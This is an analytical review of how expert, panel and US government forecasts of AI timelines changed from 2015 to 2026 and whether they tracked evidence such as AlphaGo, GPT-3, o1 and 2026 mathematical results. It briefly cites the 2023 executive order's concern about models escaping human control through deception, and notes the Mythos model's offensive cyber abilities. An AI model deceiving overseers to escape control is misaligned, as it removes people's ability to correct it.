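# Expert forecasts of AI timelines since 2015, and whether they followed the evidence

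## What is being compared, and how to tell whether forecasts followed the evidence

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing most jobs as well as people do them. The best timelines give probabilities over years (such as 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2045) rather than a single date. People have made such forecasts since at least 1950, when Alan Turing guessed how often a machine would pass his conversation test by the year 2000. Since 2015, governments have begun to use them in deciding how much research to fund, whether to regulate now or later, and how soon workers might need retraining. Over the same years, AI went from beating a champion at Go to achieving a gold-medal-level score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, so the forecasts can now be compared with a record of progress.

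The forecasters of most interest here are policy experts, meaning officials who write government reports, members of the advisory panels that governments and universities convene, and researchers at think tanks. They are mostly not AI researchers, who build AI systems or publish about them. They also differ from superforecasters, most of whom earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. AI researchers see new results first, and superforecasters have a track record, though on other subjects. Policy experts usually have neither advantage, but they are the ones who write for and advise lawmakers.

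Before 2025, hardly anyone polled policy professionals. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced LEAP, a monthly survey that began in June of that year. They note that most earlier surveys went to people who had published at leading AI and computer science conferences, and they describe theirs as the first to measure computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy professionals as separate groups. For the policy group, they chose institutions that lead the discussion of AI policy and invited research staff. Of the 881 people on their list, 96 took part, making it the largest of the four expert groups.

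For the ten years before that, the views of policy experts mostly have to come from documents, which are hard to interpret. Committees write them, they seldom contain a probability, and a phrase like "not in the foreseeable future" could mean 1% or 20%. The documents may also be biased. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an analysis of a collection of published predictions, found that people who predict AI in public statements give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts the resulting error in median dates at less than a decade. But those statements came largely from researchers and futurists. Officials face consequences for raising false alarms, so government reports might well err toward later dates instead.

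All of these sources use the terms narrow AI and general AI. Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as a Go program or a spam filter. General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, but its definitions vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, counts a system as AGI if it can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a far stricter definition, which requires a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for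 at most five times the cost of human labor. The same person could consistently forecast 2030 under the first definition and 2050 under the second. Large language models fit neither the narrow nor the general category well, which is partly why people dispute whether the distinction was ever useful.

### Where opinion stood in 2015

The most quoted numbers of the time came from a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford, ran in 2012 and 2013. They published a short version in 2014 and the full account in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Later surveys of researchers kept the name but changed the definition to cover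 every task.

Of 549 people invited, 170 (31%) answered. The sample leaned toward enthusiasts, since 72 of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. Only 29 of the 100 most cited AI authors replied, and their median date for even odds was 2050. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused because he considered the questionnaire biased. Still, the four groups' medians for even odds all fell between 2040 and 2050. Individuals disagreed more than the groups did. The mean date was 2081, compared with an overall median of 2040, because some respondents named years centuries away.

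When respondents to that survey were asked which approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 48% picked cognitive science, 40% picked artificial neural networks and 36% picked large datasets (they could choose several). Neural networks trained on large datasets went on to produce most of the next decade's progress. The 2040 date therefore did not rest on a clear, shared view of the method that would lead to HLMI.

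*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reduced each of 95 published predictions of human-level AI to a single year and compared how far ahead those years were. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 were for 16 to 25 years after they were made, as were 13 of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no better than non-experts, and that current forecasts probably shared the faults of the failed ones.

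Much of this no longer holds. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, May 2016) traced the comparison of experts with non-experts to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded how each prediction was argued, not who made it, and "expert authority" was one of its eight options. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks appeared on both sides of the comparison. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field, he did find differences. Of the predictions from AGI researchers, 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The groups are small, so these differences are only suggestive.

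*Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, explains a separate flaw in the comparison with past failures. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a year before 2012, so failed predictions are almost bound to be short-range. Suppose that in every decade people split evenly between predicting AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. The failures at any given time would then overrepresent the ten-year predictions, however good or bad the reasoning behind them. If the failures still look like the whole collection, recent predictions must follow a different pattern from the old ones, which is close to the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

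Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument holds up better. Experts judge well when a task repeats and they learn quickly whether they were right. Someone predicting when a machine that has never existed will arrive gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also separated progress that comes from sustained work, which people can forecast tolerably well, from progress that depends on an insight, which they mostly can't. Their example of a problem that needs an insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close.

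### What AI did, and when

We can tell whether forecasts followed the evidence only if we know when the evidence appeared. These twelve landmarks are a selection, and another author would replace a few of them.

- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one.
- December 2017: DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and beat the best specialized program in each.
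- May 2020: OpenAI published GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, which could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples.
- November 2020: DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could determine them.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which put a language model in front of a mass public.
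- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, which passed a simulated bar exam.
- September 2024: OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers.
- July 2025: experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.
- March to November 2026: the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar environments that people could solve and on which the leading models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.
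- May 2026: the evaluation group METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The time horizon is the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 80%.
- September 2026: OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.
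- November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The last item is the most striking and one of the easiest to check. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The proof ran to 17 million lines (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*), and a group of independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers a day after the announcement.

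This list includes only things that happened, so it makes bold forecasters look more accurate than they were. Several other predictions have not come true. No machine does every occupation better and more cheaply than people, robots have not taken over manual work in general, and there is no visible jump in GDP. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, by the government's November estimate, but it has grown faster in other quarters without AI. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), a growth rate at the low end of its recent range.

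Forecasts of economic outcomes should be judged separately from forecasts of capabilities, because a forecaster can be right about AI's progress in mathematics and still be wrong about GDP. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the disagreement among experts was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less was about how fast AI would progress.

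### Scoring forecasts that have come due

The simplest test is to wait and compare the forecasts with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25.

In 2025 LEAP asked its panel of experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. The figure for 2030 was 20%, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) that refers more loosely to a highly complex mathematical problem. The event happened in 2026, so the 2030 forecast scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the 2040 forecast scores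 (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, where lower is better. A quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2040 above 81%, which scores less than 0.04, and another quarter had put it below 30%, which scores more than 0.49.

The 0.64 is a poor score, but one such score doesn't show that the forecast was bad, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The test that matters is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, which takes many questions to measure. Scoring early also biases the results. In 2026, a question with a 2030 deadline can usually be settled only if the event has already happened. Scoring only the settled questions therefore counts the events that came early and leaves out those that won't happen by the deadline. A fair comparison uses questions whose deadlines have passed, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among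 the field's main weaknesses.

The same reasoning applies to Müller and Bostrom's respondents. Their median date for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2022, passed without it, but this doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times in ten. A skeptic who had said 1% would have given the actual outcome a probability of 0.99, compared with the survey's 0.90. The ratio of the two is 1.1, which is almost no reason to prefer the skeptic. Had HLMI arrived, the ratio would have been ten to one in the survey's favor. It would take 29 independent 10% forecasts, all unrealized, before the chance of such a run fell below 5%, and forecasts about AI are far from independent, since a single breakthrough or stall affects most of them together.

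### Looking for predictable revisions

Most forecasts about AI have not come due, so we have to learn what we can from how they changed. If a forecaster handles probabilities consistently, today's forecast equals the average of the values it might take next year, weighted by their likelihood, so the expected change is zero.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will master a certain task by 2030. They also think there is a one in four chance that an impressive result will appear over the coming year, which would raise their forecast to 50%. If no such result appears, their forecast has to fall to 10%, because 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. If they plan to stay at 20% in that case, their average forecast for next year is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 20% = 27.5%, so they should already give 27.5% today. Anyone who can predict which way their forecast will move on average hasn't used all the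 evidence they have.

Repeated moves in one direction suggest slow updating but don't prove it. A consistent forecast can fall more often than it rises if the rises are large enough to balance the falls. In the example, it falls in three years out of four, but the rare rise is three times as large. Long climbs can also happen by luck. A consistent forecaster who starts at 20% has up to a one in three chance (20 divided by 60) of reaching 60% at some point before the question closes, and one who starts at 5% has up to a one in twelve chance. A hundred experts who make that climb together don't provide a hundred separate pieces of evidence, because they all saw the same surprises. The case for slow updating is stronger when the drift appears across unrelated questions or continues after people have noticed it.

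The rule holds strictly for probabilities on a fixed question with a fixed deadline, but not for median dates, which most surveys report. A forecaster might give AI a 45% chance of arriving in 2040 and a 55% chance of arriving in 2100, which puts the median at 2100. If next year's evidence is equally likely to lower the 45% to 35% or raise it to 55%, the expected change in probability is zero. But the median will either stay at 2100 or move to 2040, so on average it moves 30 years earlier, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

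A forecaster's median date can also move later without any fault in their reasoning. Someone who sees a steady 3% chance each year has a median about 23 years away, and it will still be about 23 years away a decade later if AI has not arrived. AI Impacts makes a similar point about timelines that never seem to get closer, noting that some reasonable beliefs look the same after time has passed. A run of ever earlier medians is therefore only a hint that views have changed. If a survey also gives the probability of AI by a fixed year, that is better to track, provided that roughly the same people answered each time.

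### Separating wording from events

The remaining possibility is that answers depend more on how the question is worded than on developments in AI. One way to check is to compare how much answers vary between wordings on the same date with how much answers to the same wording vary between dates.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers about when they expected two milestones. The first was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined here as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second was the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Because occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but the FAOL date was 69 years later. By comparison, the HLMI date had moved by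 13 years since the previous survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues note that even within a single definition, the framing of the question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

This framing effect is about as large as one of the biggest revisions on record. The surveys are still useful, because a constant bias cancels out when similar people are asked the same question again. The direction and rough size of a change can be informative even when the forecast year itself is unreliable. But comparing a 2016 answer to one question with a 2024 answer to another gives very little evidence of what anyone learned in between. Government documents are the hardest to compare, because almost every report uses a different term for advanced AI from the one before.

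## United States government statements, 2016 to 2026

In October 2016, seven months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Its AI subcommittee, formed that May, wrote the report after five public workshops and a request for comment that drew 161 responses.

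### The 2016 White House report

The council divided AI into narrow and general, and defined general AI as at least matching a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It saw a "broad chasm" between the two because each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, so no single solution could be extended to cover every task. Decades of attempts had made little progress. This fairly described AlphaGo, which could only play Go.

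The council wrote that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". It said this was the consensus of "the private-sector expert community" and that it agreed. In the cover letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match the breadth of human intelligence in the next 20 years, or by 2036. President Obama told *Wired* that general AI might take three decades, five decades or forever, and that future generations would be able to see it coming.

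The council named no poll of private-sector experts to support the consensus. Its footnote gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away, which sounds more like wide disagreement. The council may have got the impression of a consensus from the public comments. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said that broadly superhuman systems were decades away and might never come. Stephen Smith of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, wrote that most researchers were skeptical of superintelligence.

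Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled AAAI's fellows the same year, and the results point the same way. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports that 67.5% expected superintelligence in more than 25 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, nobody expected it sooner, and 25% said it would never arrive. But superintelligence is a higher bar than matching people, and Etzioni offered only those four answers. A fellow who saw a 20% chance of it within 15 years would probably have chosen the same answer as one who saw no chance of that.

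The council also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, which gave numerical probabilities, and quoted its 50% chance by 2040. Linear interpolation between that figure and the survey's 10% by 2022 gives about a 41% chance by 2036, which is too high to call very unlikely. The council had grounds to discount this estimate, since the survey used an arguably easier definition and its sample leaned toward enthusiasts, but the council's only stated reservation was that such predictions are highly uncertain.

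Machine learning researchers were answering another survey while the subcommittee was at work. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results, too late for the council to use them. The respondents gave HLMI, in the stricter every-task sense, a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. A straight line between those two points gives about 22% by 2036. Their answer came close to "very unlikely" only for the automation of every occupation, which they gave a 10% chance within 20 years.

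The phrase "at least decades" leaves out that early 10% chance, which may be the most important part of the forecast for policy. With a 10% chance, preparing is worthwhile if the loss from being unprepared is more than ten times the cost of preparing. An official who reads "at least decades" will naturally plan as if the chance over the next two decades were zero, and so see no reason to prepare. The nine years ended in 2025 without HLMI, but the failure of one 10% forecast to come true does little to justify leaving it out.

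After giving its forecast, the council concluded that worries about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government's best course in the near to medium term was almost exactly the same whether or not the worries were justified. The council said the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on longer-term ones. If that is right, the advice would largely hold even if the council's forecast of when general AI will arrive was wrong.

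The word "almost" matters because some measures make sense mainly if much more general systems are close, such as requiring companies to report very large training runs or to share safety tests before a release. The council recommended neither, but the government adopted both in 2023. Hardly any system in 2016 would have been worth testing this way, though, so leaving these measures out probably did little harm before about 2020.

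### Milestones, and two replies

The council cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Its own estimate of "at least decades" was such a forecast, but the council used the poor record only to warn against optimism. One of its examples was Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade (it took 40 years).

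The report's better proposal was to watch for signs of progress. It recommended that the AI subcommittee report regularly to senior officials on milestones and update the list as expert opinion changed. It also recommended that the government follow progress abroad, and that companies tell the government when a milestone was likely to be reached soon. It described forecasting tournaments as useful, along with expert surveys repeated often enough to measure changes of opinion. It warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies more secretive.

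Some researchers at the workshops had suggested looking for a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Others had suggested a single method that covers a domain that previously needed several. The most common suggestion was transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to others. The council's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and then picks up Chinese to French, or Russian poetry, much faster.

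In May 2020, less than four years later, GPT-3 went a long way toward both the single method and the transfer between tasks, because one kind of training had given it several skills. The housecleaning robot still doesn't exist. So officials who had kept the 2016 list up to date would have had good reason in mid-2020 to reconsider the "decades" estimate, but not to abandon it.

Neither of two early replies to the council disputed the date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising". MIRI was pleased that the council had acknowledged the debate and recommended research on longer-term capabilities.

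Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was much more critical in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). He objected to the council's remark that many people compare the promise of AI to that of mobile computing, and thought the appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain a better comparison. He suspected that officials knew this and didn't want to alarm the public, and he blamed the understatement for weak recommendations on transparency. The council wanted openness about how certain federally funded state and local systems make decisions, while Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and methods of every advanced AI system.

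His suspicion fits officials' incentive to avoid false alarms, but he offered no evidence for it. He disagreed with the council about how much AI would change, but he gave no date for general AI, and his argument is compatible with its arrival in 2060.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The commission published its final report in March 2021, ten months after GPT-3.

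The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) described breakthroughs toward more general AI as "decades away and in no way guaranteed". If "decades" means at least two, the earliest plausible date had moved from 2036 in the White House letter to 2041. The wording in both documents is too vague for a precise comparison, but it shows no sign of a move toward earlier dates.

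The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence cited the GPT-3 paper in *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, its final report's chapter on the state of the technology, and admitted that five years earlier few people would have predicted systems that write almost like humans. In a footnote to the same chapter, it listed the weaknesses of machine learning: its systems are trained for narrow tasks, generalize poorly to related ones and need large amounts of labeled data. But the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, mainly showed that a model trained on ordinary unlabeled text could take on new tasks after a few examples. The commission recognized how well the model wrote but missed, or discounted, how general it was.

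One can defend the commissioners, because GPT-3 made frequent reasoning errors and they said that even the best systems lacked common sense. Eight months is also a short time for a committee to rethink a chapter in a report of several hundred pages. But the draft also said that the AI revolution "is not a strategic surprise" because people can anticipate how research will turn into applications. That is harder to defend, since the commissioners described a surprise a few pages later.

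In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work nevertheless called for defense and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, a target unrelated to general AI. The commission feared that China could overtake the United States within a decade, and thought existing narrow systems were powerful enough to justify large spending immediately. Official urgency therefore rose a great deal between 2016 and 2021, while the forecast for general AI did not change.

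### From the 2023 order to Buchanan's interview

President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release and seven after GPT-4's. The order did not predict when general AI would arrive or use the older distinction between narrow and general AI. Its central category was the "dual-use foundation model", a large model trained on broad data, useful in many contexts and capable of tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. The council had wanted fears such as AI escaping human control to have little effect on policy.

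The order initially required companies to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with the results of their safety tests. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. Officials were therefore writing rules for models they could expect within a year or two. This implies a short timeline for dangerous abilities, and it was a fairly quick response for a government. The order does not show whether anyone in the White House had also changed their mind about general AI.

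Several former staff of the National Security Commission moved to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private think tank that Schmidt founded. In *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) expected a more powerful form of AI to arrive in leaps, some of them in the next 12 to 18 months. They thought companies would build ever larger language models, researchers would combine techniques for reasoning, planning and memory, and better chips, data centers and energy supplies would improve everything built on them.

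They published the first version on September 11, 2024, a day before OpenAI released o1, and added o1 as further support in November. Their confidence therefore came first from watching models improve with scale over several years, and o1 strengthened it.

By January 2025, SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025) was predicting that "the next level of AGI" would arrive that year. SCSP took the term "level" from a Google DeepMind framework that already classed ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI. The next level requires a system to match the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. That is well below what most people mean by AGI, and it is arguable whether any system reached it in 2025.

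Even so, some of the same people had gone from "decades away" to "this year" in exactly four years, the largest revision in this history. Language models had improved enormously in that time, but the people had also moved from a public commission to a think tank that urges the United States to race China. To support the date, the memo cited a blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and SCSP's own writing. Altman has seen results that outsiders haven't, but he also has to raise money for OpenAI.

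The Washington Times reported in November 2024 that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up, had made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. The recommendation included no date, although a crash program makes little sense unless money can bring AGI within reach in years.

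The most direct evidence of the Biden team's views comes from its AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, who spoke to Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* in March 2025. In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he said the administration had laid a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office and that the next team would have to address. Klein talked of two to three years. Buchanan doubted that a system able to do almost any cognitive task would come within about four years, but he expected something close to it by then. Holdren and Smith had thought such a system very unlikely before 2036.

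The forecast did change, but it's hard to say when. Buchanan described the team's expectations after it had left office, and the 2023 order gives no date to check them against. The team could have revised its forecast within months of GPT-4's release, or only when o1 came out, six months before the interview.

### The Trump administration

According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office and three days later signed another order that in effect ended the testing requirements. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

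This turn came from an election that changed what the government wanted. No technical result explains it, as OpenAI had released o1 only four months before the inauguration and progress was, if anything, speeding up. A dislike of regulation also does not imply long timelines, since an official who expects powerful AI soon and sees China as the main threat may want fewer rules for that reason. In Paris, Vance described an industry that was "just" taking off, and by May 2025 he had read AI 2027, a scenario in which machines overtake people within a few years.

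In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong, citing the similar benchmark scores of the leading companies' models. Those scores are evidence against a scenario in which one model improves itself and leaves the rest behind, but they don't show much about how fast the models were improving as a group. In July 2025, two companies' systems had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

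The administration's view of the danger changed in spring 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials saw it as a national security risk. According to Platformer, whose columnist discloses that their fiancé works at Anthropic, the White House opposed the company's plan to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Officials discussed an executive order that might set up a formal review of new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their new models, which the renamed center was to test.

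The result resembled the policy Trump had revoked. It came while Mythos was still in limited preview, so it followed the evidence by weeks or at most a few months, sooner than any other change since 2016. It probably helped that the evidence concerned a single field and that the government could test the model itself. Officials could act on a working cyberattack without having an opinion about general AI, and Platformer doesn't quote any of them predicting when general AI will arrive.

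On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026). But fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

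On the day of the accord Trump also ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), in *What's In A Name?*, explains that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. In 2016 the council had reserved "super-intelligent" for machines that exceed people, but the new usage covers even spam filters. The name is therefore no evidence that anyone in the White House believes machines have overtaken people, and historians searching federal documents for the term will have to discard most results from after September 2026.

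In early November 2026, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026).

These remarks concern danger and rivalry and give neither a date nor a probability. The accord, which was the actual change of policy, came only two weeks after the "hoax" remark and more than a month before the "guardrails" remark, so the president's words are a poor guide even to what his administration was doing. His softer tone is therefore weak evidence of a response to the autumn's mathematical results, which began with the Navier-Stokes solution in September.

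## Standing expert panels: AI100 and the International AI Safety Report

Academic panels don't have to win elections, so their reports are probably a better guide than officials' speeches to what informed people believed at the time. The longest-running effort is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which began at Stanford University in 2014. Every five years, its standing committee appoints a new panel to review recent progress and consider what may come next. The panels have published three reports so far: in September 2016, six months after AlphaGo's win; in September 2021, a year before ChatGPT; and in November 2026, the month of the Riemann proof.

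### The typical city of 2030

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) examined how AI would change a typical North American city by 2030. The 17 authors were mostly computer scientists and included Oren Etzioni, who polled AAAI's fellows the same year. They found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own, and they thought it unlikely that anyone would in the near future. They gave no date for general AI and described the field as a collection of specialized systems, each needing years of dedicated work.

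"Imminent" and "near future" have no deadline, so the finding on danger is hard to score, though it was clearly right for the first five years. The forecasts for the city are easier to check, but most cannot be judged for another four years.

The panel did worst on driving. It expected self-driving cars to be commonplace soon, and it repeated another group's prediction that people would widely adopt them by 2020. That year Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had only just opened its taxis to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several large US cities, but people still drive themselves on most trips. The panel also thought self-driving cars would lead city dwellers to own fewer cars, but there is little sign of that yet.

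It was more cautious about home robots, predicting that the cost and unreliability of mechanical parts would limit them to narrow jobs. That has been right so far, as the home robots in common use still do narrow jobs such as vacuuming.

The panel expected cities to rely heavily on AI for public safety by 2030, through cameras that spot suspicious behavior, drones, and software that predicts where crimes will occur. Police forces use more cameras and drones, but in 2020 Los Angeles dropped its best-known crime-prediction program and Santa Cruz banned crime-prediction software.

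In education, the panel expected AI tutors to spread through classrooms and homes. They did, but the panel had mainly pictured tutoring systems designed for particular subjects, and students instead turned to general chatbots. The report's largest gap is that it has no place for a single system that tutors, translates, writes code and drafts letters. The panel divided the city into eight areas, such as transportation, health care and education, and asked what AI would do in each. That structure rested on the assumption that AI would stay specialized, so the panel was unlikely to consider general-purpose systems.

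### What the 2021 panel made of GPT-3

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the second panel, which published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* sixteen months after the GPT-3 paper. The panel counted language models among the most important advances of the previous five years. It noted that they could write news stories, poems and computer code that people often couldn't tell from human work. But it thought the models lacked a deep understanding of the text they processed, and that this fundamentally limited their use in sensitive applications. It thought the skill lay in finding uses where an incomplete mastery of language was still valuable.

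This was a fair description of GPT-3, except for the word "fundamentally", which suggests that more training of the same kind would not remove the limit. Eighteen months later, GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam. People can still argue about whether GPT-4 understood the questions, but the practical limit had moved a long way.

Littman's panel judged that the field was still far from fully general AI, but gave no date or probability. It did see progress, including models that learn from raw text without human labels. The National Security Commission, which reported six months earlier, had read the same GPT-3 paper and still listed narrowness among AI's weaknesses. So the panel interpreted the evidence better, but its overall judgment was much the same.

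Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, who sat on the 2026 panel, looked back on the 2021 report in an interview published as hpd's *„KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden“* (2026). Rahwan thought it very positive about the potential for rapid progress, but said that it had missed the arrival of ChatGPT. An announcement of a November 2026 seminar, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), puts the matter more sharply: Michael Wooldridge, the chair of the new panel, would ask why the field's own insiders underestimated how far scaling would go. (Scaling means training models with ever more data and computing power.)

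Part of the answer is that the available evidence was hard to translate into forecasts of specific abilities. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws showing that a model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as it grows. Littman's panel could have extended that curve to 2026. But the curve doesn't show which errors a model must stop making before it can pass a bar exam or prove a theorem, and nobody had a reliable way to work that out.

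### The 2026 panel

*Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wooldridge, a professor at Oxford, led a panel of 12 that included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. The panel found no consensus on what AGI is, and did not predict whether the recent pace of progress would continue. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's 12 main findings in full, which make the change since 2016 easy to see.

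| Subject | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | No date; AI consists of specialized systems | Still far off, with some progress toward it | No agreement on what the term means |
| Language | Better dialogue between people and computers | Fluent text without deep understanding | General-purpose tools in everyday use |
| Work | AI replaces tasks before whole jobs | Smaller economic effect than optimists or pessimists expected | Software and creative work changing; no effect in macroeconomic data |
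| Robotics | Narrow uses at home; self-driving cars soon | Steady progress, limited by physical surroundings | No mention of robots among the 12 main findings |
| Danger | No imminent threat to humankind | Disinformation, discrimination and misplaced faith in technology | Cyberattacks, military use, and risks once seen as science fiction |

The panel's views on danger changed most. In 2016 it treated the popular press's fears of hostile machines as a distraction. In 2021 it saw the main dangers as harms that AI systems were already causing. In 2026 it wrote that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". It also listed mathematics and software development among the fields that AI was transforming, though people had thought them beyond its reach.

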